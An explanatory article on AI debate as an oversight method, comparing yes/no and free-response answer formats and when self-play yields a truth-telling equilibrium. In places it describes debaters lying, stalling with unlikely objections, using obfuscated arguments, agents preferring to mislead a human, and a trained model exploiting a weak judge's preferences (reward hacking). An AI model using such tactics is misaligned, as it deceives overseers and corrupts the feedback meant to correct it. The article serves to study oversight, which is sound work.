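# Yes/no and free-response formats in AI debate, and which of them supports a truth-telling equilibrium

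## The debate game and the ways its answers can be set

AI debate is a proposed method for training AI systems on questions whose answers people cannot check. Two AI systems argue before a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, and the judge's verdict determines the reward each system receives in training. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) set out the method. Later versions differ in where the answers come from. In some, each debater writes its own answer. In others, the designer takes a yes/no or multiple-choice question and tells each debater which side to defend. This choice affects which behavior training rewards, and so how the trained system can be expected to behave.

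### Why train by debate

When a task has no automatic score, developers commonly ask people to rate a system's outputs and then reward the highly rated ones. This works only as far as the raters can tell good outputs from bad. Irving and colleagues order tasks by how much a person can do. On the easiest tasks, a person can demonstrate the right behaviour for the system to copy. On harder ones, a person cannot perform the task but can recognise success, as with a simulated robot doing a backflip. On the hardest, a person can neither perform the task nor judge an answer, which may contain a flaw too subtle for them to see. A second system could be trained to point out flaws, but the flaws it reports may not be real, so they would need checking too. Debate is the natural limit of this series, in which each objection can be met with another until the dispute reaches a point small enough for the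 judge to settle.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives an example closer to current practice, in which an AI agent carries out a whole research project in quantitative social science. The agent makes many decisions that its instructions don't specify. For instance, it might compute statistics for hundreds of subpopulations and then analyse only the most surprising one. Even an expert would find this hard to catch by reading the finished paper, but an opponent as capable as the agent could point to that step.

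Beth Barnes, who had run debate experiments with human players at OpenAI, argued in a 2021 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP that a single debate proves little by itself, because a win is evidence for the winning answer only if the losing side raised the criticisms that mattered. Her case for debate is that verdicts can be used to train a model. Two copies of the model argue, the winner is rewarded, and after enough rounds the model should end up giving correct answers. People need not judge every round, since a second model can learn to imitate their verdicts. Whether this works depends on which behaviour wins once both copies have become good at the game.

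### The rules of the 2018 game

The simplest version in Irving and colleagues has five steps.

1. Both debaters see a question.
2. Each debater states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The debaters take turns making statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which debater wins.
5. The game is zero-sum, and each debater maximises its own probability of winning.

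The question here is free-response, since an answer can be any sentence of moderate length. The judge follows instructions in ordinary language, such as to pick whoever said the most useful true thing. After training, the user can ask a question, stop the game at step 2 and take the answer, because the purpose of the arguing is to shape the answers.

The paper's example is where to go on vacation. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time, which puts her ahead until Bob adds that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one debater no longer expects to change the judge's mind and resigns. The debaters follow one line of dispute rather than listing everything relevant about Alaska and Bali, and a debater who abandons that line loses. If Alice drops Alaska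 and proposes Hawaii halfway through, Bob should win, because Bali was a sufficient reply to the answer she had given. Alice also has an incentive to open with a good answer, because if the judge can rank any two destinations, Bob can beat a mediocre one by naming a better one.

All of this depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that lying in the debate game is harder than refuting a lie. They treat the claim as empirical, to be tested in each setting. Their best illustration is a game they played informally, in which two people see a photograph of a cat or a dog and the judge does not. Suppose it is a cat, and Alice says that a certain small rectangle has the cat's green eye at its centre. Bob, who claims it is a dog, has to explain the green, so he calls it a blade of grass. Alice replies that a blade of grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle.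 A lie has to fit all the facts around it, so the honest player can refute it with a single fact that does not fit. At the end Alice may reveal one pixel to the judge, and that is usually enough. The example explains well why the claim might hold, but it is weak evidence, because it comes from a few informal games about pictures where one pixel can settle the question.

The paper also states the hope that, if the central claim holds, both debaters will try to tell the truth as convincingly as they can in every Nash equilibrium of the game, and that ordinary training by self-play can find such an equilibrium.

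### Zero-sum games, equilibrium and value

A game is zero-sum when whatever one player gains, the other loses. Suppose Ann and Ben each lay down a coin, heads or tails, without seeing the other's choice, and Ben then pays Ann as follows.

| | Ben: heads | Ben: tails |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann: heads** | $2 | $1 |
| **Ann: tails** | $3 | $0 |

Ben pays less with tails whatever Ann does, and when Ben plays tails, Ann earns more with heads. So Ann plays heads, Ben plays tails, and Ben pays Ann $1. This pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium because neither player gains by changing only their own choice. Ann would earn nothing if she switched to tails, and Ben would pay $2 if he switched to heads. The value of the game is the first player's expected reward when both play optimally, which is $1 here. In other games, the players may have to choose at random to reach an equilibrium. A two-player zero-sum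 game can have several equilibria, but they all give the first player the same expected reward, so the game has a single value.

An equilibrium describes the debaters' incentives, but training may not reach it or stay there. Irving and colleagues describe a bad cycle in which both debaters learn to be honest and forget how to rebut lies because they no longer practice, and then an honest debater loses for a while to one that has gone back to lying.

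### The answering phase and the argumentation phase

Debate is a much larger game than Ann and Ben's because a debater can say a vast number of things. To make it manageable, Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, split it into two phases. The debaters commit to their answers in the answering phase and can't change them when they argue in the argumentation phase.

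Splitting the game into answering and arguing lets us reason backwards. Once the question, the facts and the answers are fixed, with *a* for debater 1 and *b* for debater 2, the argument is a zero-sum game with some value *v*(*a*, *b*). Debaters who know they will both argue optimally can treat *v*(*a*, *b*) as the payoff for choosing those answers. The answering phase then reduces to a table like Ann and Ben's, with one row and one column for each answer the rules permit.

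In Kovařík and Carey's model, the debate also treats the two sides alike and chooses at random who speaks first. Swapping the answers then swaps the rewards, so *v*(*b*, *a*) = −*v*(*a*, *b*). Two identical answers therefore earn each debater zero on average, and the value of the whole answering phase is also zero. This means a debater's average reward at equilibrium doesn't show whether it is truthful, since two debaters would average zero whether they always chose the truth or always chose the same falsehood.

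In the 2018 paper's one machine experiment, the liar was much harder to beat when it did not have to commit to an answer before arguing. The debaters saw an image of a handwritten digit and took turns revealing pixels to a judge, a classifier that saw nothing else. With six pixels, the honest player won 88.9% of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start. That share fell to 74.4% when the liar named no digit in advance, could adapt its story to the pixels already revealed, and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 59.7%.

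### Who picks, and from what

For the answering phase, the designer decides which answers are permitted (yes and no, a list of *n* options, or any text) and who picks from them (the designer, both debaters at once, or the debaters in turn). Kovařík and Carey treat the set of legal answers as a separate setting, so the designer may limit it to yes and no and still let the debaters choose freely between the two. In their basic game the debaters choose simultaneously, but they mention a possible extension in which one debater sees the other's answer first.

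Laboratory experiments usually take both decisions away from the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used existing question sets, most of them multiple-choice. For the multiple-choice questions, they kept the correct answer and one wrong answer picked at random, and told each of two language models which to defend. The debates in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) also assign opposing answers to two expert models. This setup appeals to experimenters because every debate has exactly one right side, so they can count how often the judge picks it.

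Some formats lie in between. In the "open debate" of Kenton and colleagues, one debater defends the answer that the same model prefers when asked directly, and its opponent automatically gets the other, so only one side has any choice. The paper leaves for future work a version in which both debaters choose and may choose the same answer. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a proposer writes its own solution to a programming or logic problem, and a critic then states whether it agrees. The proposer's answer is free-response, while the critic's choice is effectively yes or no. Both can win or lose together, so this game is not zero-sum.

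| Who picks the answers | Yes/no, or two options | A list of *n* options | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| **The designer** | The usual laboratory experiment, as in Kenton and colleagues | The digit test of Irving and colleagues, where the liar still picks which wrong digit to claim | The designer writes two rival answers and gives one to each debater |
| **Both debaters at once** | The game of Kovařík and Carey with answers limited to yes and no | The same game with a longer list | The 2018 proposal, if the answers come simultaneously |
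| **The debaters in turn** | Open debate in Kenton and colleagues, where the second debater takes what is left | The second debater sees the first one's option before picking | The 2018 proposal as the vacation example plays it; Elasky and colleagues, with a critic who only agrees or disagrees |

The 2018 proposal appears twice in the free-text column because its rules do not fix the order in which the debaters answer. The same paper also uses other formats, with little comment on the change. Its digit test assigns one player to be honest and the other to lie. Its main theorem departs further, using a yes/no question on which Alice tries to make the judge say yes and Bob tries to make the judge say no. With optimal play, such a debate can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the question, even though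 the judge can do only quick checks. This result is about debates with fixed sides, although the paper elsewhere stresses that debaters may choose what to argue for and may both argue for the same thing.

### Three things people call truthful

A debate can be called truthful because the debaters chose true answers, because they made true statements while arguing, or because the judge reached a true verdict. A debate can meet one of these conditions without meeting the others. In the digit test, the liar could not misreport a pixel, so every pixel shown was genuine, but one of the two answers was always false and the verdict was sometimes wrong. A debater could also defend a true answer, such as the best vacation destination, with an invented fact about passports.

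Much of the literature is about verdicts. Kenton and colleagues report how often the judge picks the correct answer, which could be 100% of the time even in a format where half of the defended answers are false by design. Kovařík and Carey call a debate truth-promoting if the winning answer in every equilibrium contains no error. This is also a condition on the outcome, although in their game the outcome results from the debaters' own choices.

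In Li and colleagues' debate game, honesty means following the protocol. Alice defends a claim and Bob looks for flaws in it. If the claim is correct, Alice can always win by honestly breaking it into correct sub-claims, whatever Bob does. If it is incorrect, Bob can win with overwhelming probability by following his instructions, whatever Alice does. This guarantee covers statements and verdicts but not the choice of answers, because neither player picks a side.

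As *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) points out, a debater assigned to defend the true answer might not believe it. A debater can also sincerely defend a wrong answer. Kovařík and Carey leave this out of their basic model by assuming that both debaters know all the facts.

From here on, a truth-telling equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in which both debaters choose the true answer. The term applies to the answering phase and doesn't directly cover whether each statement in the argument is true, though a debater's expectations about the argument make one answer more attractive than another.

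### How the question arose

In *How should AI debate be judged?*, posted to the AI Alignment Forum on 15 July 2020, Abram Demski asked what rule a human judge should follow. He doubted that an honest judge, who hears both sides and rules for whichever seems more likely to be right, would reward good argument early in training or keep the debaters truthful later. In his picture of a well-trained debate, the first debater gives the true answer and the second, who must give a different one, has to lie. A judge who knows this has reason to trust the first debater before hearing any argument.

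Vanessa Kosoy found the picture strange because she had always taken debate to start from a yes/no question, with one agent arguing for yes and the other for no. Demski replied that the original paper's version was free-response. He added that if the designer fixed the sides in advance, most of his concerns about the honest judge would no longer apply, but neither would the idea of a truth-telling equilibrium. The question would instead be whether enough debating time typically exposes false claims. Kosoy asked whether a judge who rewarded the more probable answer would not make both debaters honest in the free-response version too.

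Demski's position had grounds in the 2018 paper's rules, and Kosoy's in its theorem. But her debate differed from his in both the number of possible answers and who chooses among them, and only the second difference bears on his remark about equilibrium. Debaters who choose freely between yes and no can each decide whether to give the true answer, but debaters who are each given a finished essay to defend have no such choice, even if the question has endless possible answers.

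## When each debater picks its own answer

In the vacation example, Alice said Alaska and Bob said Bali, but Bob was free to say Alaska too. Irving and colleagues emphasise this freedom under the heading "No one is forced to lie". A trial lawyer has to argue the client's side, and a competitive debater has to argue the assigned side. When the debaters choose their own answers, the designer never has to reward a system for fooling the judge. This matters because nobody knows in advance exactly what fooling a judge would consist of, and because rewarding it would train the system to deceive. Irving and colleagues would also tell the judge to punish a misleading statement once the opponent has exposed it, even if the verdict then doesn't answer the original question.

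A debater who is free to give the true answer has a reason to do so only if that answer can be expected to earn more in the argument that follows. Suppose the judge picks Bali over Alaska 80% of the time when both sides argue as well as they can, including about passports. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as −1, a debater who picks Bali earns 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average against one who picks Alaska. Alice's average rewards are then:

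| | Bob: Bali | Bob: Alaska |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice: Bali** | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Alice: Alaska** | −0.6 | 0 |

Alice and Bob each do better by answering Bali, whatever the other says, so both answer Bali. If Bali is the better destination, both are telling the truth, even though each is only trying to win. If the judge had a preference for glaciers that no argument could change, the same reasoning would lead both debaters to answer Alaska.

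### When truth-telling is an equilibrium

Kovařík and Carey's backwards reasoning produces a table like this for any question. Call the table *M*, where *M*(*a*, *b*) is debater 1's expected reward *v*(*a*, *b*) for defending *a* against *b*. As before, *M*(*a*, *b*) = −*M*(*b*, *a*), and identical answers earn zero. For simplicity, suppose the question has exactly one true answer, *t*.

If both debaters choose *t*, each earns zero. If debater 2 switches to a false answer *b*, debater 1 earns *M*(*t*, *b*) and debater 2 earns −*M*(*t*, *b*), so debater 2 gains from the switch only if *M*(*t*, *b*) is negative. The same holds for debater 1, because the table is symmetric. Both debaters choosing the truth is therefore a Nash equilibrium exactly when *M*(*t*, *b*) is at least 0 for every answer *b*, meaning that no false answer beats the truth on average.

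There could still be other equilibria in which the debaters lie, but not if *M*(*t*, *b*) is above 0 for every false *b*. Suppose debater 2 sometimes picks a false answer at equilibrium. Debater 1 could respond by choosing *t* every time. It would draw whenever debater 2 also chose *t* and score above zero on average whenever debater 2 lied, so its overall average would be above zero. But the value of this game is zero, and at equilibrium no strategy can earn debater 1 more than the value. So debater 2 can't be lying at equilibrium, and the same argument applies to debater 1.

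The difference between "at least 0" and "above 0" matters because a false answer that only draws with the true one can still be played in equilibrium. Suppose the true answer *t* beats every false answer except *b*, which draws with it. A debater who picks *b* very rarely and *t* the rest of the time draws against both *t* and *b*, and still comes out ahead on average against anything else. This strategy never loses on average, so the occasional lie is part of an equilibrium.

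This also explains what an experimenter can learn about free choice from debates with fixed roles. Irving and colleagues fixed the roles in their digit test because they reasoned that if honesty wins against any liar, a debater trained to optimal play would become honest, which restates the condition on *M*. With six pixels and a liar who had to name its digit in advance, the honest player won 87.4% of the time when it moved first and 90.4% when it moved second, for an average of 88.9%. If we treat their search as perfect play, the truth beat all nine lies in both positions on somewhere between 77.8% and 87.4% of the images, depending on how far the two sets of losses overlap. Truth-telling would be the only equilibrium on those images, while on the rest some lie could at least draw.

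### When a false answer beats the truth

Now suppose there are two false answers, *x* and *y*. The truth beats *x*, *x* beats *y*, and *y* beats the truth.

| | Debater 2: *t* | Debater 2: *x* | Debater 2: *y* |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Debater 1: *t*** | 0 | 0.4 | −0.2 |
| **Debater 1: *x*** | −0.4 | 0 | 0.6 |
| **Debater 1: *y*** | 0.2 | −0.6 | 0 |

If both debaters chose *t*, either could gain 0.2 by switching to *y*. If both chose *y*, either could gain 0.6 by switching to *x*, and if both chose *x*, either could gain by switching to *t*. No single answer is safe, so the debaters have to choose at random, as in rock-paper-scissors.

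Each debater needs to pick its answers with probabilities that the opponent can't exploit. Let *p*(*t*), *p*(*x*) and *p*(*y*) be the probabilities with which debater 1 picks each answer. Against an opponent who always says *t*, debater 1 earns −0.4*p*(*x*) + 0.2*p*(*y*), which is zero when *p*(*y*) = 2*p*(*x*). Against an opponent who always says *x*, it earns 0.4*p*(*t*) − 0.6*p*(*y*), which is zero when *p*(*t*) = 1.5*p*(*y*). Since the probabilities add up to 1, debater 1 says *t* half the time, *x* one sixth of the time and *y* one third of the time, and debater 2 does the same. This mix also earns zero against an opponent who always says *y*, since the payoff is −0.1 + 0.1.

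Both debaters now tell the truth in only a quarter of debates, and arguing doesn't make the winning answer more likely to be true than either debater's initial choice. If a win earns 1 and a loss earns −1, and *t* beats *x* 70% of the time, *x* beats *y* 80% of the time and *y* beats *t* 60% of the time, then the winning answer is true exactly half the time, which is also how often each debater initially chooses the truth.

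Truth-telling fails here because of *y*, a poor answer by most measures, which narrowly beats *t* but loses badly to *x*. An experimenter who drew the wrong answer at random, as Kenton and colleagues did with their multiple-choice questions, would find that the true answer wins 55% of debates and might conclude that truth has the advantage, which is correct on average. But a debater who picks its own answer doesn't pick at random, so the equilibrium depends on how the true answer does against the wrong answer most likely to beat it.

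The order of answering also matters. If debater 1 has to answer first, as Alice did, debater 2 can pick the best reply and gain 0.2 against *t*, 0.4 against *x* or 0.6 against *y*. Debater 1 therefore loses least by answering *t*, and debater 2 replies with *y*. A user who took the first answer would always get the truth, while a user who took the winning answer would get *y* 60% of the time.

### How feature debate works

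So far the entries of *M* have been made-up numbers. Kovařík and Carey also built a model based on the digit test, called feature debate, in which the entries follow from the rules. In this model, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, like the brightness of a pixel. The answer to a question is also a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on the features. A yes/no question fits if yes counts as 1 and no as 0.

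1. Both debaters see all the features.
2. They choose their answers at the same time. Debater 1 picks a number *a*1 and debater 2 picks a number *a*2.
3. A random draw decides who speaks first. The debaters then take turns revealing one feature each, for *N* rounds, so the judge sees 2*N* features in all.
4. The judge starts with the correct probabilities for how worlds turn out and updates them on the revealed features. The judge's final belief, *f*, is the posterior mean, which is the average of the right answer over all the worlds that are still possible, weighted by how likely they are.
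5. Debater 1 receives |*f* − *a*2| − |*f* − *a*1|, and debater 2 receives the negative of that.

A debater scores higher the closer its answer is to the judge's final belief and the further away its opponent's answer is. If *f* is 0.7 and the answers are 0.8 and 0.4, debater 1 is off by 0.1 and debater 2 by 0.3, so debater 1 scores the difference, 0.2. The debaters can withhold features but can't misreport them. Kovařík and Carey leave out lying because it wouldn't help a debater, since the opponent could point to the false report and the judge could check that feature and penalise the liar.

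This rewards debaters for predicting the judge's final estimate, as a small example shows. Suppose the question is what share of four features are yes, and the judge considers yes and no equally likely for each. Three are yes, so the true answer is 0.75. With one round, the debater who gave the higher answer reveals a yes and the other reveals the no. The judge counts the two unseen features as half a yes each and arrives at (1 + 0 + ½ + ½)/4 = 0.5. Both debaters can predict this, so both answer 0.5, and a debater who answered 0.75 would lose. With two rounds, the high debater reveals a second yes, but the low debater has no second no to show and reveals something irrelevant, so the judge arrives at 0.625. With three rounds, the judge sees all three yeses, and the best answer is the true one, 0.75.

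Speaking order doesn't matter in this example, but it often does, because the second speaker can react to the first. Let *L* be the judge's final belief if the debater pushing it upward speaks first, and *H* the final belief if that debater speaks second. *L* is never greater than *H*. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly the numbers from *L* to *H*. Averaged over both speaking orders, debater 1's reward is the distance from *a*2 to this interval minus the distance from *a*1 to it. (Their printed proof has half this amount, which doesn't change which answers are best.) Any two answers inside the interval draw, and each beats any answer outside it.

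Truth-telling is therefore the only equilibrium when *L* and *H* both equal the true answer. If *L* and *H* differ and the truth lies between them, a debater may choose it but has no particular reason to. If the truth lies outside that range, no debater will choose it at equilibrium.

If the answer depends on at most *N* features and the debate lasts *N* rounds, either debater can reveal every relevant feature alone. Each can therefore force the judge's belief to the truth, so *L* and *H* both equal the truth. The guarantee covers *N* features rather than 2*N* because the opponent may spend all its turns on irrelevant ones.

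Some questions need less time, such as those where the features are independent pieces of evidence for and against a claim. Each piece then multiplies the judge's odds by a fixed amount, so each debater shows its strongest pieces, the speaking order doesn't matter, and there is a single optimal answer. For example, if the odds start even, the best evidence for the claim multiplies them by 4, and the best evidence against divides them by 2, a one-round debate ends at 2 to 1, or a probability of 0.67. If the supporting side had one more piece that it had no time to show, worth a factor of 3, the correct odds would have been 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. The error comes from the evidence left unshown, and it is small if that evidence is about equally strong on both sides. The judge can stop early once the debater who is behind can no longer move the judge's belief past the midpoint between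 the two answers. Kovařík and Carey also show that if each successive feature matters less, the error shrinks steadily as rounds are added, long before the debaters have revealed everything.

### Questions on which feature debate fails

Outside such favourable cases, a debate that is too short can end far from the truth. Suppose two debaters have five rounds to argue about whether every step of a ten-step proof is valid, and all ten steps are. The judge gives each unseen step an independent, even chance of being valid. The debater arguing for yes can show five valid steps, while the opponent talks about something else. With five steps still unseen, the judge's belief that the whole proof is valid is 1/32, so the optimal answer is about 0.03 when the truth is 1. In Kovařík and Carey's version, features vary continuously, so the judge gives zero probability to an unseen feature being exactly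 1, and the error reaches its maximum of 1. The question is unfair to the debater arguing for yes, because the opponent could have settled the matter in one turn if even one step had been invalid.

The next kind of question is an exclusive-or. For example, suppose a lamp is on when an odd number of ten switches are up. Any unseen switch could change the answer, so the judge's belief that the lamp is on stays at ½ until all ten are visible. In five rounds neither debater can show all ten switches alone, and the debater who would lose if the truth came out doesn't have to show any. The only optimal answer is therefore ½, which is wrong by ½ whether the lamp is on or off.

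The answer ½ is wrong in a fairly harmless way, though, because it accurately reflects what a judge could learn in the time. Irving and colleagues wanted debaters to have this option. They would have the judge reward a debater who admits ignorance and successfully argues that it is justified. The argument is essential, since debate would be useless if a debater could win every question just by claiming that nobody can know.

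A slight change makes the lamp question much worse. Suppose the judge believes that each switch is almost certainly down, when all of them are up. Each revealed switch then reverses a confident belief, so the judge sides with whoever spoke last. *L* is now close to 0 and *H* close to 1, and almost any answer is optimal.

Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this by swapping the speaking order. When both answers lie between *L* and *H*, the debater who speaks second gains exactly the distance from *L* to *H*, and the judge's possible error is at least half that distance. So if the swap changes the result a lot, the debate is probably far from tracking the truth, and the designer can find this out without knowing the right answer. A small change doesn't show that the debate tracks the truth. In the ten-step proof and the first lamp question, *L* equals *H*, so the order makes no difference,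 but the answer is still wrong.

The last failure is that the dishonest debater can stall. Suppose an unlikely problem would, on its own, make the true answer wrong, and an equally unlikely fact would remove the problem. In an argument over a published study, the problem might be that someone altered the data file the night before publication, and the fact might be that they only renamed a column. Together, the two possibilities leave the judge's belief unchanged until someone mentions one. Once the dishonest debater reveals the alteration, the judge's belief in the true answer drops to zero, and the honest debater has to use a turn to explain the column name. The dishonest debater can raise several such problems, and one that takes a single turn to raise may take five facts, and so five turns, to explain away. If the honest debater runs out of rounds, the judge goes with a surface impression.

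These debaters can only reveal features, so they argue less effectively than people can. In ordinary language, Alice could claim that all ten steps of the proof are valid. Bob would then have to name a step he disputes, and the judge could check it. Kovařík and Carey think such high-level claims, and the commitments they create, are critical for debate to succeed. Their model leaves out these claims, so its failures are best read as warnings about what can happen when debaters can't narrow down a dispute.

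### Yes/no questions with a free choice of side

The derivation of the equilibrium conditions holds for any number of answers. If the designer permits only yes and no, and each debater still chooses its side, the whole table depends on one number, the reward for defending the true answer against the false one. If that reward is positive, the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell the truth. If it is negative, both choose the falsehood. If it is zero, every combination of answers is an equilibrium. A cycle like the one between *t*, *x* and *y* can't occur, because it requires three answers.

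Shortening the list of answers can make truth-telling more or less likely. In the failing example, removing *y* makes truth-telling the only equilibrium, because the truth beats *x*. Removing *x* instead makes both debaters lie every time rather than half the time, because *y* beats the truth. A designer who doesn't know which answer is true can't tell which of these effects a removal will have.

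The same restriction changes the errors in feature debate. Let yes be the true answer and count it as 1. The reward for defending yes against no is then *L* + *H* − 1, which is positive when the midpoint between *L* and *H* is above ½, so the judge only has to lean towards the truth. If the judge's final belief will be 0.6, debaters who may give any number answer 0.6, while debaters restricted to yes and no both correctly answer yes. When the judge leans the wrong way, the restriction makes the error worse. On the ten-step proof, defending yes against no earns about −0.94, so both debaters say no, and their answer doesn't show how little the judge had seen. On the lamp question, yes and no are equally good, and the answer that would have signalled ignorance is no longer available.

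### What the debaters have to be like

The derivation holds only if the debaters know all the relevant facts, argue perfectly and expect the same of each other. If one debater is stronger, it may win with the worse answer. Kovařík and Carey expect that a losing debater may also complicate the argument to make the outcome more random, as people do in Go. The rewards must also be zero-sum, because if both debaters could gain together, each might keep quiet about the other's errors.

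*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a developer would have to show to rely on debate. One requirement is that no dishonest answer earns more than an honest one when both debaters play their best responses. This must also hold for debaters with realistic limits on computation, because otherwise training may never reach the equilibrium.

The second requirement is hard to meet because of obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that neither debater can find with a feasible amount of computation. In classic forms of debate, a debater who can't point to the flaw in the opponent's argument loses, and a dishonest debater can use an obfuscated argument to force a draw. By the reasoning about ties above, a draw is enough for an equilibrium to include the false answer. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) sets the rewards so that a debater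 who obfuscates should lose. In its protocol, only one debater, A, answers the question, while the other, B, contests the answer. The protocol counts as successful if every equilibrium has A answering almost all questions correctly.

Li and colleagues give a stronger guarantee for a class of yes/no problems that debaters can break into parts without the conclusion depending on any single part. Honesty is a dominant strategy there, since it works whatever the opponent does, and the guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas prover-estimator debate is only guaranteed to be correct on average. The debaters in Li and colleagues' game have fixed roles, but the right side can always be expected to win, which is what the table *M* requires. If the debaters could choose sides before playing, both would have a reason to choose the true one.

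### What the judge has to be like

The judge in feature debate knows the correct probabilities and updates on each feature without error, but never considers why a debater chose to show that feature. This causes the problem in the ten-step proof. The debater arguing "no" knows every step and would gain by exposing a bad one, so a judge who took this into account would infer from the absence of a bad step that the proof is probably sound.

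Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, study a judge who does plan for the debaters' motives, by announcing in advance how each pair of arguments will decide the winner. In their example, a politician hears two economists, one for raising the minimum wage and one against. Of 40 past increases, 32 support one side and 8 the other, and the politician doesn't know which side has the 32. The politician has time to check only four examples from each economist. Both economists can supply four, so the politician can't learn from the examples alone which side has more support.

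The politician can still learn something by making the choice of examples harder. In one rule that Heckett and Conitzer analyse, the politician announces a random ranking of all possible arguments, and the side with the higher-ranked argument wins. If an argument is a set of four examples, the side with 32 examples has 35,960 sets to choose from and the side with 8 has only 70, so the weaker side will hold the top-ranked set about 0.2% of the time. The economists' sides are fixed here, but an economist free to pick a side would do far better with the well-supported one. The method works only if the politician can verify the examples and the right side has many more of them. Finding the best rule can also be very hard, since even deciding whether a perfect one exists is NP-complete, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case.

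A truth-telling equilibrium is hard to reach without verification. *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?* (2025) proves that a zero-sum debate can end in a "babbling equilibrium", a term from the economic theory of cheap talk. Each debater is trying to persuade, their messages carry no information, and the judge can do no better than ignore them. The judge then relies on first impressions, so the truth beats a false answer only if it already looked more plausible. Irving and colleagues similarly pointed out that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never gets to see the coin.

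*Rational Alignments of Superintelligences via Debates* (Sornwanee, 2026) changes the answering phase by having any number of AI agents answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers. The human can only pick an answer that some agent has given. If the agents disagree, they present evidence over several rounds, and the human weighs it without considering who selected it or why, much like the judge in feature debate. An agent is rewarded when the human adopts its answer, and agents who gave the same answer share the reward. The agents also slightly prefer the human to be wrong.

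Sornwanee considers a question with two possible answers, where evidence is slightly more convincing when it supports the true one. All the agents choose the truth if their number is even and the falsehood if it is odd. With two agents, for example, if the first lies, the second can tell the truth, win the debate and keep the whole reward. The first therefore tells the truth, and the second does better by agreeing and taking half the reward than by lying and losing.

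With three agents, whichever answer two of them support will win, because the truth's small advantage in evidence can't make up for being outnumbered. If the first two disagree, the third decides which answer wins. It gets half the reward either way, so its preference for misleading the human, however slight, leads it to choose the falsehood. The other two anticipate this and choose the falsehood from the start.

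This relaxes the assumptions of simultaneous answers, two debaters and strictly opposed interests, but keeps the main assumption that the truth has an advantage in argument. If false answers have slightly more convincing evidence, two agents both choose the falsehood even when they would slightly prefer the human to be right. The debate must also be long enough for the truth to win. If the human starts out 90% sure of the false answer and each piece of evidence for the truth counts 10% more than a piece against it, the two-agent debate has to allow 22 rounds. In equilibrium, both agents give the true answer and the human adopts it without a debate, so the agents never use those rounds.

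## When both debaters give the same answer

If the only equilibrium is for both debaters to tell the truth, and training reaches it, Alice and Bob both answer Bali. In the comments on his 2020 post, Demski objected that such a debate gives no training signal. The judge sees only one answer, so the verdict can't train either debater to give a better one.

In feature debate, two identical answers are equally far from the judge's final belief, so both debaters always receive zero reward. This is true whether they reveal the most important features or the most trivial ones, so training doesn't favor good arguments over bad ones.

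The 2018 game gives debaters more to compete over, because the judge picks the one who said the most useful true thing. Two debaters who both say Bali can still compete to explain it better or to catch each other's mistakes. Irving and colleagues hoped for this kind of contest but warned that behaviour near the equilibrium depends on how the judge weighs a better argument against an exposed flaw.

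A judge who must choose between identical answers may also reward style. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a language model on maths problems with a weaker model as the judge. In a side experiment without debate, the judge chose between two of the model's solutions to the same problem, and the chosen solution received a reward of 1 and the other 0. The model learned to exploit the judge's errors faster than when the judge assessed one solution at a time, because the judge preferred solutions for reasons other than correctness. A model that solves 70% of the problems, roughly the level in their main runs, gets both solutions right in at least 49% of pairs. The final answers in those pairs are the same, so the judge has little except presentation to distinguish them. These pairs are a plausible cause of the faster exploitation,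 but the experiment didn't test this.

Agreement is a worry partly because it can come before the answers are good. The two debaters are usually copies of one network, which keeps them equally strong but also makes them likely to agree from the start. If the network gives its most common answer 90% of the time, two copies agree in at least 81% of debates, whether that answer is true or false. At 99%, they agree in about 98%.

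### Ties that pay nothing

When both debaters give the same answer, the simplest rule is to flip a coin or give both zero. Kovařík and Carey break ties at random in their model, and Kosoy suggested a coin flip for free-response debates. This rule keeps the truth-telling equilibrium under the conditions derived earlier, which assumed that identical answers earn zero. In the discussion of Demski's post, Kovařík thought that letting the second debater repeat the first one's answer would give a poor training signal but might lead to better equilibria.

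Demski feared that training would stall on a mediocre answer. Kosoy replied that a payoff of zero is only the middle of a scale from −1 to 1, so a learning algorithm should keep looking for something that earns more. She is right about the incentive, because if both debaters give a mediocre answer *w* and the true answer *t* beats it, either debater would gain by switching to *t*.

However, the algorithm has to find *t* first, and the debater has to defend it well enough to win. Suppose the network answers *w* 98% of the time, *t* 0.1% of the time and something hopeless 1.9% of the time. Against *w*, it wins 60% of debates when it defends *t*, earning 0.2 on average, and 10% when it defends a hopeless answer, earning −0.8 on average. Only one in twenty of its answers other than *w* is *t*, so those answers earn about −0.75 on average.

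An algorithm that learns about each answer separately would slowly learn to favour *t*, while one that mainly learns how much to vary its answers would learn to stick to *w*. If the network defended *t* so badly that it won only 45% of those debates, both algorithms would learn to avoid the true answer. Demski raised the same obstacles without numbers: the right answer may be rare, most variations are worse than the usual answer, and the debater may not yet be able to defend the right one.

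Kosoy accepted that debaters have no incentive to find flaws in an answer they share, so these debates may give less feedback. This could contribute to the cycle in which honest debaters forget how to rebut lies. Irving and colleagues describe a possible remedy, which is to train against a pool of opponents from different stages of training. An older copy would still give some of its old answers, and the current debater would have to argue against them. The first version of the Go program AlphaGo used such a pool, but later versions did not. The paper doesn't claim that a pool always prevents the cycle.

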